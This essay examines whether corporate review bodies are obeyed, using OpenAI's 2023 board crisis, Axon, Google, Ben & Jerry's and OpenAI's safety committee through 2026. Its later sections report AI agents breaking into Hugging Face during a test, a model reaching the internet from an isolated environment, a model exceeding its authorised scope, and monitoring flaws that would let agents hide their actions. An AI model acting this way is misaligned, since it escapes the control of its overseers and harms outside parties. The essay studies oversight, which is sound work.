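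The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who was chair. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Around noon on Friday 17 November, those four told Altman by video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. In their public announcement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which held 49 per cent of the commercial arm and had committed up to $13 billion, found out minutes before the public did.

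Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned to bring Altman back. Microsoft publicly promised to stand by OpenAI while privately pressing for his return. According to Fried and Reiter, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the directors appointed an interim chief, Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team and that their colleagues could join them.

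On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. They objected to how the board had removed him and wrote that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI". Reported signature counts differ because the number rose all day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported around 500 at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gives 738 at 5.10 pm Eastern time. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

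Both Murati and Sutskever signed. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it, as PYMNTS reported.

People who threaten to resign in protest usually risk their income. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, and because it was open to the whole company, nobody had to worry about leaving alone. Staying loyal to the board might have cost employees more, because Thrive had been preparing to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth far less if the staff left.

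The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Microsoft got a non-voting observer. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the changes as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance", according to Fortune (2023). Altman regained his board seat the following March.

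### What the dismissal was about

At first many people assumed that the directors had dismissed Altman over a safety dispute. Shear denied this on his first day. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

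WilmerHale concluded that the old board had described its reasons accurately in public, and had expected the dismissal to ease problems in management without destabilising the company. O'Brien and Hadero report that the firm also found the directors had acted within their discretion and in good faith, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm criticised the directors for moving quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns, according to The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024). The review drew on 30,000 documents and many interviews. However, the board that received it had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back, and OpenAI released only a summary of the review.

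More evidence came out in April and May 2026, during a trial in Oakland. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had accused Altman, Brockman, the company and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. The jury ruled against him on 18 May. The case didn't depend on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman, but several of the people involved had to testify about it.

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but "a pattern of behavior" (Newsday). She said it began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. He had been thinking about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and Quartz (2026) reports that he testified to collecting evidence of what he saw as a pattern of deception. Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times,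 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification. He accepted that there had been misunderstandings but denied trying to deceive the directors, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Nadella, whose company, Microsoft, provided money and computers that OpenAI depended on, reportedly testified that nobody had ever given him a clear reason either, but the only account of this is *Altman takes the stand, calls Musk’s departure a morale boost*, an article on an obscure website.

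The dismissal therefore didn't decide whether a model was safe enough, which makes it weaker evidence about rulings that do. But the directors distrusted Altman about safety information, among other things. Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because the board was used to not being well informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for *The Verge*. A board can't rule on a release it doesn't know is coming. The WilmerHale finding and the directors' accounts can be reconciled, because the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind but thought they couldn't rely on Altman to tell them about one.

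Toner and McCauley, who had held almost unlimited legal power over OpenAI as board members, argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves (Fortune, 2024). They had come to hold the fourth view, that the state must have final authority.

### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

One of the directors' complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had jointly set up to review AI systems before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises this account from the journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI.

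Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman hadn't told the directors about that either. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test. The users didn't know they were trying an unreleased model.

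The joint board had a right to review the test, but Microsoft avoided review by not submitting it, so there was no ruling for Microsoft to defy. Hardly anyone outside the two companies could have noticed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* about it in June 2024, more than a year later. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it. By then GPT-4 was an established product, and Microsoft suffered no known penalty.

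Outsiders know little about the joint board's membership, its rules or what it did when it found out. Still, of the five cases, this one is closest to the situation a modern safety committee would face, because it involved an actual model and a review before deployment. Resistance also took the least effort in this case, because nobody had to argue with the board, replace its members or find a gap in the wording of its rules.

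### Axon's armed drones

Axon sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces. Its AI Ethics Board, made up of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, could only advise, but had a good record for an advisory body. Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with influencing Axon's decisions to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

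The board spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan to put Tasers on drones or robots. Axon wanted to run a small pilot in which police could use such a drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The majority accepted that the weapon might save lives and that Axon was willing to adopt real safeguards. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* describes their doubts that police forces would follow the rules, given that officers had already used Tasers on children and restrained people. A literature review the board had commissioned found mixed evidence on whether Tasers affect how often police use force. The board had also worked out conditions in case Axon went ahead anyway, such as a ban on autonomous weapons and a requirement that legislators approve each force's use of the drone.

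Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, as the board was starting to write its public report, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop armed drones, guided by surveillance cameras, for schools and other public places. The board had never considered this use. Its members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, but Smith wanted the idea in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). He had proposed drones in schools as early as 2019, in a book (Fortune, 2022).

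Nine members resigned on 6 June. They said they had always known they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but this time it had also broken its commitment to consult them. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports that the board had 13 members. The resigning members say it had 12, which fits the 8–4 vote.

Axon halted the project that same Monday, four days after announcing it (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*). The members who resigned had outside support. The EFF, a digital rights group, had urged people to ask Smith hard questions during his online Q&A with the public.

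Axon's board got the company to stop, at least for a while, without any power to make it do so, whereas OpenAI's directors had almost every power and lost within five days. One reason may be that Axon gave up little by pausing a drone that didn't yet exist. The public reaction might also have made Smith back down even if nobody had resigned. The pause wasn't final either. The former members published their full reasons when Axon was again promoting armed drones at a company conference, and The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. The members could also resign only once, and with nine of them gone, few people were left inside the company to object the next time.

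### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year to discuss questions such as facial recognition. The council could only make recommendations. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April, Google ended the council before it had met, saying that it couldn't work as intended in the current environment.

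The council collapsed over an appointment before it had given Google any advice, so the case is not evidence of whether companies comply with rulings. Google chose all eight members, apparently without consulting the staff whose work they would discuss, and the staff refused to accept one of them. Google presumably wanted a range of political opinion, which is a reasonable aim for a body that has to earn trust outside the company. But the choice that might have reassured conservatives in Washington lost the council the support of Google's engineers. A safety committee that needs backing from both staff and government will face the same difficulty.

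### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the ice cream company with an independent board. Under the terms Fried and Reiter describe, nine of the 11 seats went to directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever filled the other two. The board had "primary responsibility" for the brand's social mission and integrity. It could block uses of the trademark, including licences, that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

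For twenty years the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says its objection persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont.

In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided that the company should stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and East Jerusalem. The company announced that the sales were inconsistent with its values and that it wouldn't renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which ran to the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence promising that the brand would stay in Israel under another arrangement. The board had not agreed to this and told NBC so the same day. The company could hardly stay in Israel and leave only the territories, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live.

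Governments and investors opposed the decision. The US State Department criticised the boycott movement, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within a short time, though it had also just published disappointing results. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over several months, but other causes are even more likely to have contributed over that longer period. The campaigners who had demanded a boycott supported the board, but they had no comparable power over Unilever.

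In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with the Israeli licensee by giving him permanent rights to the business there, including the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. The Ben & Jerry's board sued a week later, after the deal had closed. The merger agreement stated that a breach would cause irreparable damage and entitle Ben & Jerry's to an injunction, but a federal judge refused one that August because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. A contract for a safety committee can likewise state what a court should order in an emergency, but the judge doesn't have to order it.

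In a settlement that December, the board won a promise from Unilever of $5 million for human rights groups. Unilever later also promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on almonds from Palestinian farmers. The two sides later disputed the settlement too. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which imposed a nine-year term limit on the board's independent directors, counting years already served. This disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign the new owner's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the company had appointed. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

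Fried and Reiter call the danger that directors like these will harm investors and achieve the opposite of their mission "Ben & Jerry's risk." They think this happened at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee became an owner, and at OpenAI Altman stayed while researchers known for their concern about safety left. Fried told Gioino that the directors' attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it. Fried and Reiter also point out that when Sutskever and Murati started their own companies, neither gave outside guardians such power.

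The argument is a useful warning that a review body can do too much as well as too little, but Fried and Reiter can't show what OpenAI would have been like if the directors had done nothing, and those researchers might have left anyway. The paper also discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration linked to one of the disputes. *Social Mission Impossible* (*Wash U Law Review*, 2024) instead blames the trouble at Ben & Jerry's on a parent company that nobody could hold in check, and proposes giving the parent legal duties towards its subsidiary's mission.

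The two readings differ partly over what the contract covered. Fried and Reiter argue that the company's historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability and farming, and that its articles called for a "nonpartisan" approach. The board relied on its responsibility for the brand's values. A contract that gives one side "social mission" and the other "operations" doesn't make clear who decides on a sales licence that falls under both. The words "safety and security" in the contract for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could create the same ambiguity.

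### The four views and the five cases

| Body and decision | Formal power | Reasons given | Who resisted | Who backed it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, 2023 | Full control of the company | One sentence about candour | Nearly all staff, Microsoft, other investors | No organised group | Reversed in five days; three of the four directors left the board |
| Deployment Safety Board, 2022: nobody asked it about the India test | Review before release | None, because it made no ruling | Microsoft | OpenAI reportedly advised against the test | The test went ahead |
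| Axon's ethics board votes against a drone pilot, 2022 | Advice only | A report was under way | The chief executive | Civil liberties groups and other critics | Ignored, then a pause; nine members resigned |
| Google's council, 2019: no decision | Advice only | None | Over 2,000 staff opposed one member | Few people | Dissolved after nine days |
| Ben & Jerry's board ends sales in the occupied territories, 2021 | Contract, with disputed limits | A short public statement | Unilever, investors, several US states | Boycott campaigners | Sales continued; all the independent directors had gone by January 2026 |

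Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI suggests that legal power is not enough to make a board's ruling final. The directors had the right to dismiss him, the law firm WilmerHale agreed that they had acted within it, and no court overturned their decision. They reversed it themselves because almost all of the company's employees were about to leave.

Defenders of legal powers can reasonably reply that halting a launch requires much less cooperation from staff than replacing a chief executive. In 2023 the directors had the right to decide who ran the company, but no contract could have made 770 people keep working under a chief executive they hadn't chosen. The SSC now has an explicit power to halt releases, and if it used that power, employees would only have to refrain from releasing the model. They could still threaten to leave, but they would have to care about one product as much as they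 cared about Altman and their shares.

Ben & Jerry's is harder to reconcile with this view. Its board had a detailed contract, a stated right to an injunction and the will to sue, all of which would also protect the SSC. Unilever still completed the deal before a judge could consider it, and a change to the bylaws later removed the directors. Defenders of the view can fairly say that the contract was badly drafted, since it left the licence dispute open and let the owner change the bylaws. But they could say the same of any contract that failed, and Ben & Jerry's contract was more explicit than most.

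The second view, that people accept decisions from independent bodies that follow a fair procedure, predicts the result at OpenAI well. The directors gave Altman no hearing, offered the staff one vague sentence and consulted none of the people whose cooperation they needed. The employees complained about this. Axon's board is the counterexample. Its members took more than a year, weighed the benefits, commissioned research and proposed conditions in case they lost, but Smith announced a more ambitious plan anyway. He had always been free to reject their advice, so a fair procedure seems to have given him little reason to change his mind about a project he had wanted for years.

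The view that rulings hold only with outside backing explains the most cases. At OpenAI, every group that could hurt the company took Altman's side. At Axon, public critics targeted the company, and it paused. In India, almost nobody could have seen the breach, so Microsoft had little to fear, as the compliance model described earlier predicts. At Ben & Jerry's, pension funds and politicians could hurt Unilever far more than the boycott campaigners could. But all these explanations came after the event. On the morning of 17 November 2023, few people would have predicted that 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff would sign a letter against the board.

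The fourth view doesn't predict which side wins a private dispute. Its advocates would point out that some of the people affected had no part in these disputes, such as the Bing users in India and the pupils whom Axon's cameras would have monitored. Governments did get involved in the Ben & Jerry's dispute, but they acted as investors and critics and helped to defeat the board. Public authorities may therefore oppose a company's review body as well as support it.

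### Missing reasons or missing backers

Five cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and they are famous because they ended badly. A board whose ruling everybody accepts rarely makes the news. The public knows about the Waterbury factory only because the board mentioned it in a lawsuit years later, and Axon's board revealed several of its successes in its resignation letter. Anyone who counted only the public conflicts would conclude that review bodies nearly always lose, even if they usually won in private.

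Each case also has several possible causes. OpenAI's directors gave no reasons, had no backers, misjudged the staff, moved against a popular chief executive and threatened the value of employees' shares, all in one weekend. Microsoft's offer made their position worse, and any one of these factors might have been enough to defeat them.

Of these causes, it is most important to separate the board's failure to explain its reasons from its lack of backers, because a future committee could fix the first much more easily. Sutskever's change of mind is the best evidence available. He knew the reasons better than anyone, since he had collected much of the evidence himself, but he still signed the letter when it looked as if the company would fall apart. Murati signed too, despite serious doubts about Altman's honesty. More explanation would probably not have changed either decision. But most of the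 other 745 signatories had heard only that Altman wasn't candid, and some of them might have hesitated if they had read what Toner and Sutskever later said in court.

The reasons eventually came out in Toner's 2024 interviews and at the 2026 trial, and no comparable revolt against Altman followed. This is only weak evidence that reasons alone don't move people to act, because by then Altman had been back for months or years, several of his critics had left, and nobody was asking the staff to choose.

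A better test would be a board that dismissed a chief executive or halted a major model after a proper hearing and published a detailed explanation the same day, while staff and investors still had strong financial reasons to resist. If they forced the board to back down, lack of support would be enough to explain such failures. If they accepted the decision, the OpenAI board's silence in 2023 would look much more important. The opposite case would be a board that gave few reasons but had the support of its engineers and largest customers from the start. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic came close to this, but the department could punish the company, which no private board can do.

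Without waiting for a crisis, researchers could adapt the lockdown experiment by asking employees of AI companies to imagine that a safety committee had halted a launch. Some would read detailed reasons for the decision and others a single sentence. Separately, some would be told that the main investor supported the committee and others that it wanted the launch. Each employee would then say whether they would help prepare the launch anyway. People may behave differently when their own shares are at stake, but the answers would at least show whether detailed reasons or the investor's support matters more.

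Even a perfect experiment of this kind would miss that explaining a ruling can win a committee support. If OpenAI's directors had published their evidence on the Friday, some employees, a few customers and perhaps a regulator might have spoken up for them by Monday, before the letter had 700 names on it. To measure this effect, researchers would have to record how much support a committee has before it explains a ruling and again a few days later.

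## Whether today's safety committees are obeyed, and who would know

Most of the boards in those five cases lost in public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has had no such defeat, but for its first two years outsiders also had almost no evidence that it had ever ruled against the company. In late 2025 a reporter asked its chair, Zico Kolter, whether it had ever had to halt a release. He declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

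### What Kolter told the court

Kolter had to say more in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes, he said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. Many other times, its requests for information or more data before its final review had delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

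Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that the committee affects what OpenAI does. He was under oath, and Musk's lawyers had good reason to look for flaws in his account. But the public still doesn't know which models he meant, how long they were delayed or what worried the members. A chair would also understandably want to describe his committee as effective.

Kolter spoke of requests, as he had in the 2025 interview, although the memorandum with California lets the SSC require a halt. A request leaves the decision with the person who receives it. Managers may have complied because they thought they had to, or because they agreed that the model wasn't ready, and only the first reason would show that the SSC had authority in Raz's sense.

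The delays caused by data requests may be more revealing than the formal ones. OpenAI's published procedure doesn't require a vote before a launch, so a manager who waits for the committee to finish its questions is treating its review as necessary even though the rules don't require its approval. OpenAI also says the committee reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. In a statement for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee "performs oversight of major model releases". The practice may therefore be stricter than the written rule, at least for the biggest launches.

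### Why perfect compliance proves little

Suppose the committee disagrees with management ten times in two years. Waiting would delay the company by a week in two of the cases and lose it a quarter's growth in the other eight. The members expect management to defy or bypass them in those eight, and they fear that one open defeat would destroy the committee's authority. They therefore contest only the other two, and management complies in both.

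Suppose a safety committee and management have ten disputes, but the committee rules on only two, and management obeys both rulings. An outsider who sees those rulings would calculate a compliance rate of 100 per cent. If management would have defied the committee in the other eight disputes, the rate across all ten would have been 20 per cent. The outsider can't tell, because those eight disputes produced nothing observable.

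Vanberg's judges face the same temptation when they expect politicians to evade a ruling. George Priest and Benjamin Klein described a related problem in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). They argued that parties tend to settle cases whose outcome they can predict, so the cases that go to trial are not representative of all disputes.

Two rulings would be weak evidence even if the committee had picked them at random. If management obeyed only half of all rulings, and each case were independent, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it obeyed both.

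A very strong committee could issue few rulings and meet no pushback, just as a timid one could. Managers who know that the committee will stop a badly protected model have a reason to fix the safeguards before the review, which leaves the committee with little to stop.

To tell whether a safety committee has authority, an outsider would need to know what the company lost by following its rulings and what the committee allowed. One two-month delay while a rival was launching a competing model would be better evidence of authority than fifty one-day delays.

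OpenAI's Astra model shows how hard it is to judge what a committee let pass. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said it would update its Preparedness Framework before making such an announcement, but it hadn't, and the framework didn't yet spell out safeguards for that level. Yet OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run on 28 August and planned to release Astra soon. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when it needed them instead of taking them from an existing standard.

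A strict committee might have insisted that OpenAI finish the new framework first. But the members of OpenAI's committee may have examined the improvised safeguards and found them good enough, which would be a reasonable decision. They may also have objected privately and given way, or not had the chance to object. The public record is consistent with all of these possibilities, which have very different implications for the committee's authority.

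### The committee's part in the decisions of 2026

Kolter testified two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal security test, so his two delays are no evidence of how the committee has fared since. People well below board level seem to have made the decisions that led up to the break-in. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required", and after the agents crashed an internal server in early July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

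Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about any of this. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Even if the members had known, they might have doubted their power to act, because their best-documented power is over releases and this was a test.

After the break-in, OpenAI said the SSC would oversee its investigation. This gave the committee a visible role, but overseeing an investigation is different from ordering managers to do something they don't want to do.

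OpenAI then paused some of its training twice. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September a model reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

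Altman and Brockman describe the September pause as the company's own decision. According to Free Press Journal, they wrote in their November essay that OpenAI had accepted a real competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other developers held themselves to similar standards. This is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes accept delays for safety, particularly after an embarrassing incident, but it doesn't show that they would do so if a committee told them to and they disagreed.

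The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may be more informative, because OpenAI had planned to release it publicly in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI cites the model as an example of holding back when "we need more time to meet our safety standards".

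If the SSC ordered OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra against management's wishes, this would be the strongest known case of an AI company obeying its review body. OpenAI's account doesn't credit the committee with the decision. Management may have decided alone, or Kolter may have told Altman privately that the committee would refuse. The public announcement could have looked the same either way, so the case isn't yet evidence for or against the committee's authority.

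In the same November document, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by the SSC. This wording makes the SSC's role less certain than it was in the 2025 framework, where OpenAI wrote that the committee "provides oversight" of leadership's decisions.

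The new wording may simply reflect the number of decisions, since a committee of directors can't and shouldn't examine every request to let staff try an unfinished model. But somebody then has to choose which decisions the committee sees. If management chooses, it can avoid a refusal by not asking, as Microsoft did with the joint safety board in India. Written criteria for what must go to the committee, such as any model at the High level or above, would remove most of this worry.

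### A part-time committee

The SSC had four members in late 2025, all of them part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation had hired several people to give away money, but it had no chief executive.

Under the restructuring agreements, the commercial company must supply the foundation with the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The contract that governs this support isn't public, so the SSC may have help that outsiders don't know about, but those helpers may work for the company they are supposed to check. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the foundation a "grantmaking organization". He didn't mention the SSC, and he probably would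 have if he thought of it as a real check.

A committee without staff could not keep up with the reading. Three outside researchers from METR and another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident alone. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

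Committee members without their own staff also depend on OpenAI's safety teams, which may have become weaker. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Paul Christiano's appointment improved matters. Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology, joined the OpenAI foundation's board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2026. A day later he warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He asked the rest of the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior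 and results".

One more part-time member can't replace a staff, but Christiano can understand a technical report without help and has already said publicly what worries him. If management ignored a ruling and he resigned, journalists would certainly ask why, though a duty of confidentiality might limit what he could tell them. This makes ignoring a ruling somewhat riskier for management.

His appointment also met the memorandum's requirement that a second director, besides Kolter, sit only on the foundation's board by late October. It came about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners of the agreement's first year. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Two of those nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July and run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

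Two documents could have resolved some of these doubts. The restructuring agreements require the commercial company to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, and the first was due around the end of October. OpenAI had also promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain found that neither document had appeared by September, and neither seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's November document describes new requirements, such as a written safety case for each stage, but it is a public explanation and doesn't replace the framework.

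### What an auditor would look for

The standard way for companies to find out whether people follow their rules is an internal audit department, which checks the work of other departments and reports to the board. This lets directors learn about problems that managers are reluctant to report. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI companies should have one too. He thought it could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns.

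The best-known success of internal audit was at WorldCom, an American telephone company. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, its head of internal audit, and her team found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and the fraud became public within weeks.

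An audit of the SSC's rulings could work like this:

1. The auditor goes through the committee's minutes and lists every order, request and condition.
2. From the company's computer records, the auditor makes a separate list of every major training run and every model that went into use, including among employees.
3. The auditor compares the dates. If a model went live while an order against it was in force, management defied the committee. If the committee never saw a model that its rules covered, management bypassed it.
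4. For each major decision, the auditor asks the engineers who ran the tests whether the committee received all the important results.

The second list has to come from the computers, because a manager who wanted to hide the "research preview" would leave it off any list he wrote. This kind of audit would have caught Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, which no record of the joint board's rulings would have revealed. It also wouldn't require much judgement about AI, so an ordinary audit firm could do most of it. Developers make few enough major launches that the auditor could check them all.

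OpenAI's commercial board is supposed to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, but *Not For Private Gain* found no public confirmation that the committee exists. An internal auditor who reported only to that board would be reporting to people who might have allowed any breach the auditor found, so the foundation should also get the findings.

An external auditor is more independent of management if management doesn't choose the auditor. After WorldCom collapsed, Congress gave the audit committees of listed companies responsibility for hiring and paying the outside auditor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could similarly choose the people who check the company's safety work. The company currently negotiates with them itself.

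### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tried out embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the company. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. Within three weeks, the two researchers had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

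The public got only a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the researchers hadn't checked this.

This pilot is a strong argument for letting outsiders in, because two people found serious faults in less than a month. But it also shows that an assessor can learn much that the public doesn't.

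In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The accounts in thezvi and Mother Jones describe these terms:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview | Two reports, after redactions |
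| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader look at monitoring awaits agreement | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Few published details | General lessons; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

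None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. thezvi considers such checking the primary purpose of embedded evaluators, and it is the only purpose that bears directly on whether the SSC is obeyed. Apollo's team could spend four months establishing that a model is honest without learning that the SSC had told the company to wait.

Apollo's team might still learn of a breach by accident. Suppose an engineer tells them that OpenAI launched a model after the SSC had ordered a halt. The team couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or they could prove it some other way. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, they could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited their conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had declined to confirm a claim, but they might not know what the claim was.

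The redaction rules have a similar gap. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot. But most records of the SSC's rulings would presumably count as confidential, so OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove them.

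The engineer would also have to reach Apollo. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in the same report that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to each other. Evidence of an ignored order would quite likely appear there first.

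OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that assessors are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. AI companies also fear that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival, which is reasonable when a model costs billions to develop.

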